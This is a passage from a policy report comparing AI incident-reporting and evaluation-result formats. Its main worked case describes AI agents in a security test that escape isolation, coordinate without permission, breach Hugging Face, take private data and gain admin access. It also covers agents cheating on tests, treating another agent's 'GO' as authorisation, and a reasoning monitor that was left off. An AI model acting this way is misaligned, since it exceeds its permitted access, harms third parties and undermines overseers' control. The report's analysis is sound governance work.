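In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. The models ran as agents that could take many steps by themselves, and they had fewer safeguards than the versions OpenAI offers to customers.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also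 gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The facts came out in stages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know which model was involved. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the cause, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's longer account of 26 August dated the agents' first message to one another to 12 May.

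#### In the OECD's and ETSI's fields

The two companies' accounts would fill the main AICIE fields, and the OECD criteria behind them, roughly like this:

| Field | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the AI system | Direct cause | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Affected stakeholder | AI system developer |
| First known occurrence | Weekend of 11–12 July | 12 May, 26 May, 9 July or 10 July |
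| System and version | Unknown | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Developer | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Severity | Incident or serious incident | Incident or serious incident |
| Type of harm | Economic/property | Economic/property |
| Unintended or wrongful use | Probably yes | Unclear |
| Breadth of deployment | Unknown | Pilot project, as the nearest option |
| Highest autonomy | Human out of the loop | Human out of the loop |
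| Action taken | Mitigation and remediation | Mitigation and remediation |
| Steps to reproduce | Blank | Blank |

A recipient of both records could easily treat them as two incidents, one by an unknown AI system and one by OpenAI's. AICIE has no identifier to connect them, and the dates might not help. OpenAI could reasonably date the incident to 12 May, when one agent left a note for others; 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet; 9 July, when an agent took control of part of an application on another company's platform; or 10 July, when the agents first had access to Hugging Face accounts. A record dated 12 May would be 60 days earlier than one dated 11 July, outside the 45-day window that Allmendinger and colleagues used to match records with similar wording.

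The harm is also hard to classify. Hugging Face mainly lost control of private data and credentials, but the list of harms has no entry for a loss of confidentiality, and the closest is "Economic/property". "Digital security" is listed under AI principles, where somebody counting harms might not look.

On 16 July Hugging Face had good reason to suspect that a person had sent the agents, which would make the incident a wrongful use. By August it was clear that OpenAI had been running an ordinary test and its models had done something nobody asked for. Answering "yes" to the question about unintended or wrongful use would group the case with scams and deliberate attacks, but answering "no" would hide how far the agents departed from their task.

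AICIE's optional field for steps to reproduce the incident is useful when a chatbot gives bad advice, but here it would contain instructions for a break-in. Both companies could leave the field blank, but they couldn't use AICIE to share its contents with only one trusted recipient.

#### As a STIX bundle

This bundle, abbreviated like the one for the phishing email, describes the breach from OpenAI's point of view:

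```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "id": "bundle--2",
  "objects": [
    { "type": "identity", "id": "identity--2",
      "name": "OpenAI" },
    { "type": "identity", "id": "identity--3",
      "name": "Hugging Face" },
    { "type": "incident", "id": "incident--1",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--2",
      "name": "AI agents breached Hugging Face during a test",
      "description": "Agents left their test environment and obtained limited private data.",
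      "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--clear"] },
    { "type": "software", "id": "software--1",
      "name": "Internal Model 1", "vendor": "OpenAI" },
    { "type": "software", "id": "software--2",
      "name": "GPT-5.6 Sol", "vendor": "OpenAI" },
    { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--3",
      "relationship_type": "related-to",
      "source_ref": "incident--1", "target_ref": "software--1" },
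    { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--4",
      "relationship_type": "related-to",
      "source_ref": "incident--1", "target_ref": "software--2" },
    { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--5",
      "relationship_type": "related-to",
      "source_ref": "incident--1", "target_ref": "identity--3" }
  ]
}
```

Unlike AICIE, the bundle has a handling marking and an identifier, which Hugging Face could use to link its own incident object to OpenAI's. But nearly everything about the incident is in one sentence of free text, and the bundle doesn't make clear that Hugging Face was the victim, because "related-to" means only that there is some connection. OpenAI could invent a relationship called "harmed", but other organisations' software would not recognise it.

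The agents are also hard to fit into a STIX object. A threat actor is a person, group or organisation with malicious intent. OpenAI had no such intent, and its models are not people or organisations. The malware object is for malicious code, which doesn't describe a general-purpose language model trying to pass a test. That leaves the software object, which can hold a name, vendor and version but has no field for how much freedom the software had.

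Hugging Face could use OASIS's draft incident extensions to record the loss of confidentiality as an impact and the replacement of its credentials as a task. The extensions would still leave out how OpenAI had set up the models and what the agents did before they reached Hugging Face.

#### What the agents did

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, propose a way to fill that gap. They drew on 23 experts to identify 17 elements that describe an agent in a security report:

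| Part of the description | Elements |
|---|---|
| The agent and its path to the incident | Messages with the user; reasoning text; sources and versions of outside data; data read and written; autonomy by design; autonomy in practice |
| What the agent could do | Trust boundaries; tools available; tools used; actions on the operating system; the agent's identity; chain of delegation; authentication tokens |
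| Other agents | Planned arrangement of agents; actual arrangement; coordination protocols; messages between agents |

The elements for reading and writing data matter because some agents keep a memory between tasks. Something an attacker plants in that memory in March can change what the agent does in June, so a record of the June conversation alone would not show the cause.

Several elements come in pairs, one for what the designers allowed and one for what happened. The breach of Hugging Face shows why this is useful. OpenAI planned for the agents to work alone on separate tasks, but they formed a group in which some looked for weaknesses, others searched for credentials and others coordinated the work. AICIE's single field for the highest level of autonomy would have the same value for this group as for one agent working within its instructions.

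To record the chain of delegation, an incident report would have to state both who gave each instruction and whether they were entitled to give it. In one episode that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on their message board, and the first took this as permission. A field that listed only who instructed whom would make the second agent look like a legitimate supervisor.

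These 17 elements could produce very large records. Hugging Face alone had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and many events are hard to interpret alone. For example, Pustozerova and colleagues note that a web agent's log might show a click at a certain point on the page when the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve". They leave open which elements should be mandatory and how far back the logs should go. In OpenAI's case, logs that began a week before the breach would have started almost two months after the first message.

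Their list is mainly for agents that an attacker has compromised, but they suggest it could also describe incidents that an AI system caused, and give OpenAI's case as an example. The list has no fields for the victims or the harm, so it would work best as an addition to another format.

#### What each format leaves out

| Format | What it could record about the breach | What it has no specific place for |
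|---|---|---|
| OECD criteria and AICIE | Industry, type of harm, general level of autonomy | Identifier, handling marking, loss of confidentiality, safeguards in place |
| STIX 2.1 without extensions | Identifiers, corrections, markings, links to other records | Harm, autonomy, the victim's role |
| STIX with the draft incident extensions | Loss of confidentiality, progress of the response | The models' settings, messages between agents |
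| AI Flaw Report | The models' tendency to cheat, with evidence | The course of the breach across several organisations |
| Bieringer and colleagues' questions | Origin of the model, safeguards in place | Several cooperating agents, AI as the attacker |
| Pustozerova and colleagues' elements | Tools, messages, planned and actual autonomy | Victims, harm, response |

Every format in the table needs free text to cover the whole case, and few people would finish a form that combined them all.

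OpenAI identified four patterns behind the breach: the agents cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Other developers could look for each of these flaws in their own models. Four AI Flaw Reports linked to one incident record would probably help them more than a longer incident record.

OpenAI also built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. That finding may matter more to customers than the account of the breach, because it concerns the version they use. But the OECD, AICIE and STIX incident records have no field for an evaluation result like this.

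### Whether safety and security need separate formats

The breach was a security incident for Hugging Face and a safety failure for OpenAI. While preparing AICIE, ETSI found a "basic bifurcation" between the information people need for AI safety and the information they need for AI security. ETSI does not explain how it reached this finding, but the series reflects it by listing a third part for a "Security Container" in addition to the common container. ETSI also identified three groups of users: third parties that collect incident information, governments with national repositories, and companies that deal with vulnerabilities in their AI products.

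Bieringer and colleagues make a more detailed case for a separate format. Someone investigating an attack needs to know what the attacker wanted, which parts of the system they could reach and which defences they got past. General AI incident forms have little room for this. The OECD's criteria, for example, have one checkbox for wrongful use, with a short explanation.

They also doubt that ordinary security formats are adequate for AI incidents. An attack's success may depend on the model's weights and design, which companies often keep secret. CVE catalogues weaknesses found in particular products. By contrast, researchers already know many general weaknesses of AI models, but not whether anyone exploits them in practice. A report on an AI attack is therefore most useful if it explains what the attacker did.

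Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that security reporting usually assumes that an attacker harms the organisation running the system, and that a patch will make the system safer. AI safety, by contrast, is concerned with people outside the system whom it might harm, even if nobody has attacked it.

Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge the objections that regulators might force companies to reveal enough about their models for CVE to work, and that existing AI incident databases could expand to cover security. They also accept that more than 25 questions may be too many, and are open to a smaller set.

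Most AI vendors have not adopted separate rules for AI security. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Neglect may explain some of this, but a vendor might also see no need for new rules if it can treat an AI vulnerability as a breach of ordinary security goals.

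The best argument for a common core is that both kinds of reader need many of the same facts: which system was involved, when the incident happened, whom it harmed and what anyone has done about it. Garris describes such a role for the ISO/IEC standard. Its drafters have compared its elements with CVE, ATLAS (MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems), reporting schemes for medical devices and consumer products, and AI laws in the EU and California. The standard would complement those schemes by describing the AI system and the harm. For example, a hospital could keep its medical device report and add the AI elements to it.

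Many incidents also involve both security and safety. Whoever planted the false review attacked the pharmacy's chatbot, and the attack put a child in hospital. If the pharmacy reported the hidden text to a security body and the boy's hospitalization to a safety body, each might never learn what the other had been told.

Even information that seems specific to security can be useful for other kinds of incidents. Bieringer and colleagues exclude AI systems that carry out attacks, so the breach of Hugging Face largely falls outside their format. Yet their question about existing safeguards is one of the most useful to ask about that breach. OpenAI had a system that monitored its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

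A common core also has drawbacks. Committees could keep adding fields to it, and the labelling exercise by Bieringer and colleagues suggests that security staff may classify harm poorly. But one person doesn't have to complete the whole record. The pharmacy's security manager could describe the planted text while its chief pharmacist describes the overdose, as long as both parts have the same identifier.

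ETSI is probably right that the two groups need different information, but a single format with a small core and an optional security section would meet both needs. The sender could add that section later. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI system had broken into its servers, but not whether a criminal had sent the system or a test had gone wrong. If it had needed to choose between a security form and a safety form that day, it would have had to guess.

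## Formats for AI evaluation results

Suppose a second pharmacy chain rents the same model, asks its chatbot 200 questions and gets 18 dangerous answers, where the first chain got 62. The second chatbot may be safer, or the second chain may have asked easier questions, used a newer version of the model or capped the length of the answers. Readers can't tell which of these explains the difference without knowing the settings.

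In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B had published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) attributes the gap to the evaluation harness, the software that runs a test on a model and logs the outputs and scores. The higher score came from HELM, a harness from Stanford University, and the lower one from lm-eval-harness. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that gaps of up to 20 percentage points between nominally identical tests are not uncommon.

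Harnesses can differ even in how they mark a multiple-choice question. One may check whether the model's written answer matches the correct letter, while another may count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. A model that writes "The answer is B" could fail a strict check for the letter B and still give B the highest probability.

A single calculation can also produce two numbers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. A program adds up the model's prediction errors over the whole text (the summed loss, L), divides by the length of the text (N) and takes the exponential:

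perplexity = e^(L/N)

Some scripts measure the length in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and others in words. For Llama-2-7B, the same L gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. For the older OPT-6.7B, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29. Llama is therefore ahead by 5.4 points per token and 3.5 per word. Comparing Llama's per-word figure from one paper with OPT's per-token figure from another would give a gap of only 2.1.

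With AI agents, the software around the model matters too. This software, called a scaffold, gives the model tools and controls what information it receives at each step. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Batzner and colleagues list scores for two Claude models in two scaffolds:

| Model | Claude Code scaffold | CORE-Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
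| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

A buyer who saw only the CORE-Agent scores would conclude that the older model was better.

### The Every Eval Ever schema

Every Eval Ever (EEE) is a schema and public database for evaluation results. It provides one JSON format for results from harness logs, leaderboards and papers, but doesn't run tests itself. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities and companies, launched it in February 2026. EEE's designers collected structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110 more.

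The first pharmacy chain could record its result like this:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "dose-questions/example-ai_chat-3/1773964800",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1773964800",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Pharmacies",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.87" },
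  "model_info": {
    "name": "Chat 3",
    "id": "example-ai/chat-3",
    "inference_platform": "example-ai",
    "additional_details": { "application": "CounterChat 4.1" }
  },
  "evaluation_results": [
    {
      "evaluation_name": "dangerous_dose_rate",
      "source_data": {
        "dataset_name": "Dose questions", "source_type": "other"
      },
      "metric_config": {
        "lower_is_better": true, "score_type": "continuous",
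        "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1
      },
      "score_details": {
        "score": 0.31,
        "uncertainty": {
          "standard_error": { "value": 0.033 }, "num_samples": 200
        }
      },
      "generation_config": {
        "generation_args": { "temperature": 0.7, "max_tokens": 500 }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The long number is a date, 20 March 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970.

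#### Source

The source block identifies who produced the result. It also contains either `evaluation_run`, which means the score comes directly from a test, or `documentation`, which means somebody copied it from a paper or leaderboard.

The `evaluator_relationship` field records the tester's relationship to the model's developer. The pharmacy is a customer, so "third party" is probably the best fit. The field is harder to fill in when a leaderboard republishes a developer's own score. EvalEval's *Review summary*, a July 2026 list of comments on the schema, includes an open request to define the field more clearly, rename it or simplify it.

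#### Model

The model block contains the model's name, a standard identifier and how the tester accessed it. A tester who rents the model names the platform, and one who runs it locally names the software and its version. The platform matters because the same model can have different input length limits on different platforms, or be offered in a compressed form that performs worse.

The pharmacy tested a chatbot built on a rented model, but the schema has named fields only for the model. The chatbot's version has to go under `additional_details`, where contributors can enter anything. A program that collects results by model identifier would therefore list the 31% under Chat 3, even if a faulty plug-in in the pharmacy's chatbot caused most of the dangerous answers.

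#### Generation settings

Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and `max_tokens` caps the length of an answer. The block can also hold the prompt template, whether the model reasoned before answering, and an agent's tools and limits. Each result can have its own settings, so the pharmacy could report runs at two temperatures in one record.

#### Results and what they mean

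A score of 0.31 is good if it measures how often a model writes abusive text, but poor if it measures how often the model's code works. A program can use the compulsory `lower_is_better` field to distinguish the two cases. Other fields hold the range of possible scores, the standard error and the number of questions, so a reader can calculate that a score of 0.31 on 200 questions represents 62 dangerous answers.

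#### Individual questions

The pharmacy can attach a second file with one line for each question, containing the prompt, the answer and the score. For an agent, the line can include every message and tool call. The main record can store the second file's hash and line count, so a recipient can check that the file is complete and unaltered.

### Few required fields

The pharmacy could delete the temperature, length limit, platform and standard error, and the record would still be valid. Batzner and colleagues made these fields optional because a stricter schema would have excluded most existing results, but this means a valid record can report a score without the settings used to produce it.

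EEE also accepts results that contradict each other. The database can include both LLaMA scores, each with the name of its harness. The validation software warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them. If a developer complains that a leaderboard tested its agent with an outdated harness, the maintainers keep the leaderboard's record, mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new one.

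Contributors can't edit a record once the maintainers have accepted it, because an edit could change the data behind a published analysis. To correct a mistake, they submit a new record, and the maintainers add a note to the old record pointing to the new one. If a record should never have been in the database, the maintainers mark it as retracted but don't delete it.

These rules for corrections are still a proposal, because no dispute had arisen when the paper came out. Version 0.2.2 of the schema has no top-level field for a retraction or a link to a newer record, and contributors can't add their own top-level fields. Until the schema has a standard place for this information, a program could easily include a retracted score in an average.

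Each submission gets a random file name, so the same result submitted twice looks like two results. Analysts have to decide which records are duplicates.

### Converters for harness logs

Hardly anyone would type such a record by hand. EEE has converters for three common harnesses, whose logs differ a good deal:

| Harness | How it stores a run | What the converter has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI, from the UK's AI Security Institute | One log with the task, settings, steps, scores and individual answers | Turn each platform's way of naming a model into one standard identifier |
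| HELM | A folder of at least four files | Combine settings, prompts and scores from different files |
| lm-eval-harness | One results file, with answers in separate files if the user saved them | Extract the model's details from a string of comma-separated settings, and reverse a field called `higher_is_better` |

Conversion can introduce errors. If an answer in an lm-eval-harness log has no numerical score, the converter enters zero and marks the answer wrong. Anyone who later studies the individual answers can't tell whether the model answered wrongly or the scoring failed. If one optional file is missing from a HELM folder, the converted record may have no overall score.

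Still, converters give EEE an advantage that MISP also had. The evaluator works in familiar software, and the shared format is a by-product.

### What the database contains

By 4 May 2026 the database had about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks (standard tests), drawn from 31 reporting formats. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and 12% from Hugging Face. The database is therefore mostly a collection of scores already published elsewhere.

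The model count is too high. The list of the most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and for "Gemini-2.5-Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro". It also includes human test-takers, who serve as a comparison, as a model.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all these tests would cost up to about $370,000. They assume 1,000 short questions per test, an expensive model and a second model to grade the answers. With a cheap model and no AI grader, the estimate falls to about $4,000. Neither figure includes testing agents, which costs much more.

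#### How complete the records are

| Information | Average share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or repository of the source | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform used to run the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

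These averages give each of the 31 formats equal weight, which makes the database look better documented than it is. When every result counts equally, the platform is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of cases, because the largest collections rarely include it. IBM Research compares 2% for the platform, which is a share of results, with under 25% for temperature, which is an average across formats. This comparison greatly exaggerates how much more often people report temperature.

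#### Checking old results

Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older open models and compared the score of each answer with HELM's published logs. Most scores matched, but the individual answers also revealed problems that a total would have hidden:

- On a test of matching product listings, the two runs had used different questions. They followed the same HELM instructions, but the rows of the dataset were in a different order.
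- On a reasoning test, the published answers from a model called Pythia were blank and so had scored zero. In the new run Pythia did write answers, though few were right.
- On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the model's output.

The second case shows the value of keeping individual answers. Anyone who saw only the published score would have concluded that Pythia couldn't do the task, when in fact the software had failed to return the model's answers. EEE made the fault visible but not its cause, because neither record included enough detail about how the model had been run.

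In another analysis, Batzner and colleagues used models' individual answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Questions from Wordle Arena, a word game, were generally harder than those from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and varied more in difficulty. The researchers suggest that GPQA may soon be too easy to distinguish between models, while Wordle Arena will remain useful for longer.

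### Evaluation Cards

EEE records are designed for software, and few officials or hospital managers would want to read one. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a website that turns these records into pages that people can read. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations. The site combines EEE's results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and merges different spellings of the same model's name.

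It also records which part of a test a score refers to. For example, a leaderboard might report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The site places this score in a hierarchy of five levels: the MATH family, the Artificial Analysis index that published it, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced section, and accuracy as the measure. EEE has no equivalent hierarchy, and a commenter in EvalEval's review complained that an average over a suite of tests looks just like a score on a single test.

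Each page has notices about four things: whether the record includes the settings needed to rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports disagree. Researchers can see which fields are missing, while the default version for other readers uses sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Reuel and colleagues applied these checks to about 102,000 results. They grouped results by model, benchmark and measure, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Every group of agent results lacked both the plan the agent followed and its limits on time or messages. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the site's live front page, gives a lower figure, with 78% of results having an undisclosed setting. Reporting may have improved, but the site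 may also have added better-documented sources or changed what it counts.

Only 1.8% of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5%. That count is hard to interpret because the 5% threshold is the same for every test and doesn't allow for chance variation. If the pharmacy retested the same chatbot on 200 newly drawn questions, over a quarter of the time the new score would differ from the old one by more than five percentage points.

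### Guidance written for people

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes how to run automated tests. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed it in July 2026. It is mainly for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks, and it doesn't cover tests of agents or of a model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member of the network, reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network will turn to agents next.

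The network recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, provider, exact version of the test's code and all settings. Evaluators should also label each run as a trial, a tuning run or the final test. Otherwise, someone who reads the logs later might mistake an abandoned trial for the final result.

The document also explains why identical settings aren't always the fairest. Evaluators should always grade different models by the same rules, but to measure the most each model can do, they may need to prompt each one differently, because a prompt that suits one model can confuse another. Scores from different prompts can therefore give a fairer comparison than scores from the same prompt. An EEE record can include the prompt, but it has no field for whether the evaluator tried to find the best prompt for the model.

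Canada's institute wrote companion guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the country's industry department, ISED, published. Under the guidance, evaluators should disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 isn't clearly better. For the pharmacy's 62 dangerous answers out of 200, a similar calculation gives about 25% to 38%.

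These documents are checklists for prose, whereas EEE is a format for data. Two evaluators could follow the Canadian guidance perfectly and publish reports that no program could combine. They could also submit flawless EEE records of a test that doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Some of what the institutes ask for fits into EEE and some doesn't:

| What the guidance asks for | Where it goes in an EEE record |
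|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Named fields |
| Temperature and similar settings | Named fields |
| Model and prompt used to grade answers | Named fields |
| Confidence interval | Named field |
| Ties to the developer | One field with a few fixed answers |
| Whether safeguards were on or off | Free-form details |
| Whether this was a trial or the final run | Free-form details |
| Purpose of the test | Free-form details |

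Fields for the safeguards and the type of run would be easy to add, since each has only a few possible answers. The purpose of a test needs an explanation, so a long text field or a link to a report would probably work better than a menu. ISED expects evaluators to use more report templates, but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

### A government's unpublished test

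Most of the scores collected for EEE were public. Suppose instead that a government institute tests an unreleased model on 150 secret questions about biological weapons. It is willing to tell allied institutes the score but wants the public to know only that the test took place.

| What the institute has | What the schema allows |
|---|---|
| Secret questions | A private dataset, for which the record needs only a name |
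| An unreleased model | A compulsory name and identifier, which could be a code name |
| A score it won't publish | A compulsory number |
| Settings it won't publish | Optional fields, which it can leave out |
| Transcripts it won't publish | An optional reference to a separate file |
| Limits on who may read the record | No field |

The score causes the most trouble. The institute could replace the percentage with a scale such as low, medium and high, which the schema supports. If it doesn't want to reveal even that, the scale can include an "unknown" level, written as -1, but the public record would then be false because the institute knows the score.

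The `lower_is_better` field is also awkward for tests of biological weapons knowledge, because a higher score means that the model is more capable but also more dangerous. One institute might enter "false" because it is measuring ability, and another "true" because it is measuring danger. Software that used this field to rank both sets of results would put the most dangerous models at the top of one and the bottom of the other.

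The schema has no standard way to indicate that a value exists but is withheld. If the temperature is missing, the institute may be keeping it secret, may have forgotten to record it, or may never have known it. The institute could write "withheld" in a text field, but not in a numeric one. It could explain the missing value under `additional_details`, but without an agreed label, software couldn't find the explanation. EvalEval's reviewers haven't yet decided even how to use "unknown", or whether text and numbers need different rules.

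OASIS's draft incident extensions for STIX settle a similar question with a rule that a missing victim count means the sender isn't sharing it. That rule wouldn't work for EEE, because most of its missing values come from old papers whose settings were never published. EEE would need a separate marker for each withheld value, preferably with a contact for people who have a good reason to ask.

The reference to the transcripts comes closest to what the institute needs. The institute could fill in the number of transcripts and the file's hash but leave out the file's location. An allied institute that later received the file through a private channel could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. But this would be an improvised use of those fields, and a reader might assume the location was missing by mistake.

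ISED gives more guidance on this case than the schema does. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need the details to fix a weakness. When evaluators can't release dangerous questions, it advises them to describe how they wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps to publish harmless invented examples. It also recommends holding back part of an ordinary test so that developers don't train later models on that part.

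The institutes could still use EEE's schema among themselves without putting anything in the public database. They would have to agree separately on markings for how records may be handled, or send the records inside a format that already has such markings, like STIX or MISP.

### Whether developers want comparable scores

A developer that can choose its own harness, prompt and scaffold can pick the combination that makes its model look best, so it may have little reason to publish settings that would let others check the score. On this view, EEE solves a technical problem that developers benefit from leaving unsolved.

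Some of the evidence supports this. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. On average, the outsiders' results included 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers' included 0.0%. But the outsiders had no model to sell and still left out most of the settings, so carelessness must explain part of what is missing. The contributors who collected the results also copied many of them from papers and leaderboards, and may have missed settings that the developer had published elsewhere.

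There is little sign that the largest developers contribute directly. The database's list of 27 source organisations includes Google DeepMind, with 108 results, and Amazon's research arm, with 16, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Even the listed companies may not have submitted their results themselves, since a volunteer could have copied the published scores.

Some companies do take part in other ways. Researchers at IBM, which develops its own models, help lead the project, and people from Meta, Cisco and the AI company Writer co-wrote the paper. IBM Research quotes Jan Batzner, who co-leads EEE, as saying that more metadata could especially help small model providers. That is plausible, because buyers may trust a famous company's score but want to see how an unknown company got the same score. Outside the project, a proposal at Drupal, which makes open-source software for websites, would base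 its own format for AI test results on EEE's schema.

Contributors can now also send EEE results to Hugging Face, where they appear on the model's own page. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that a score there needs only the dataset, task and value fields, and can link back to the full EEE record. The converter supports four benchmarks so far. Before submitting a score, it checks the page for a different existing score and reports any conflict.

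This puts results where customers are likely to see them, but it also lets developers hide results on their own models' Hugging Face pages, including lower scores reported by outsiders. Developers can't remove those scores from EEE, but far fewer customers will look there.

Outsiders can test models that anyone can download or rent, and publish the settings, without the developer's help. They depend on the developer for unreleased models and for details such as which safeguards a commercial service was running. In Reuel and colleagues' data, developers were the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% of those on safety benchmarks. Agent scores also depend more than other scores on the choice of scaffold.

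## Whether a missing format is what holds AI organisations back from sharing

The case for a common format assumes that organisations hold records others could use, that they would share more of them if sharing were easier, that a common format would make it easier, and that recipients would act on what they received. If any of these assumptions is false, a good schema may still be worth having, but it won't lead to much more sharing.

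There was little evidence either way until 2026, when AI agents repeatedly escaped from developers' tests and each developer had to decide what to disclose and to whom.

### Records that nobody had read

Developers hold records that would help one another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Any other developer using that partner's tests would have wanted to know. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post by Irregular, a company that runs tests of this kind, mentions one incident that involved several of its customers.

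Developers also look for similar incidents when they hear of one. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI announced in July that its agents had breached Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. An announcement in ordinary prose was enough to prompt their search.

A company can also have a record of an incident without knowing it. Anthropic checked for further cases by scanning its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Few smaller companies could afford a search on that scale.

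Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

### What the law makes companies report

A legal duty could make the cost of sharing less important, because companies would have to report anyway. These are the main rules:

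| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Now |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, which train the largest models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Now |
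| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| US securities rules | Public companies | Four business days after deciding that a cybersecurity incident matters to investors | Now |

Article 73 will probably produce few reports for some time. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates. Even then, an Irish pharmacy might not have to report dangerous advice from its chatbot, because a shop's product assistant probably isn't high-risk unless the company offers it as a medical device.

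*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal duty in the United States to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model. A developer that discovers such behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public if the incident exposed no personal data, harmed no consumers and made no difference to investors.

State laws do little to fill that gap. Fischer and Presta (2026) compare the American and European rules in *AI Goes Off Script* and conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

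#### California and the breach of Hugging Face

SB 53 requires very little from a company that has to report an incident. Counsel Stack's copy of the law lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through a portal, which California's Office of Emergency Services describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

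The difficulty is that few incidents qualify. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth category could apply. It has three conditions:

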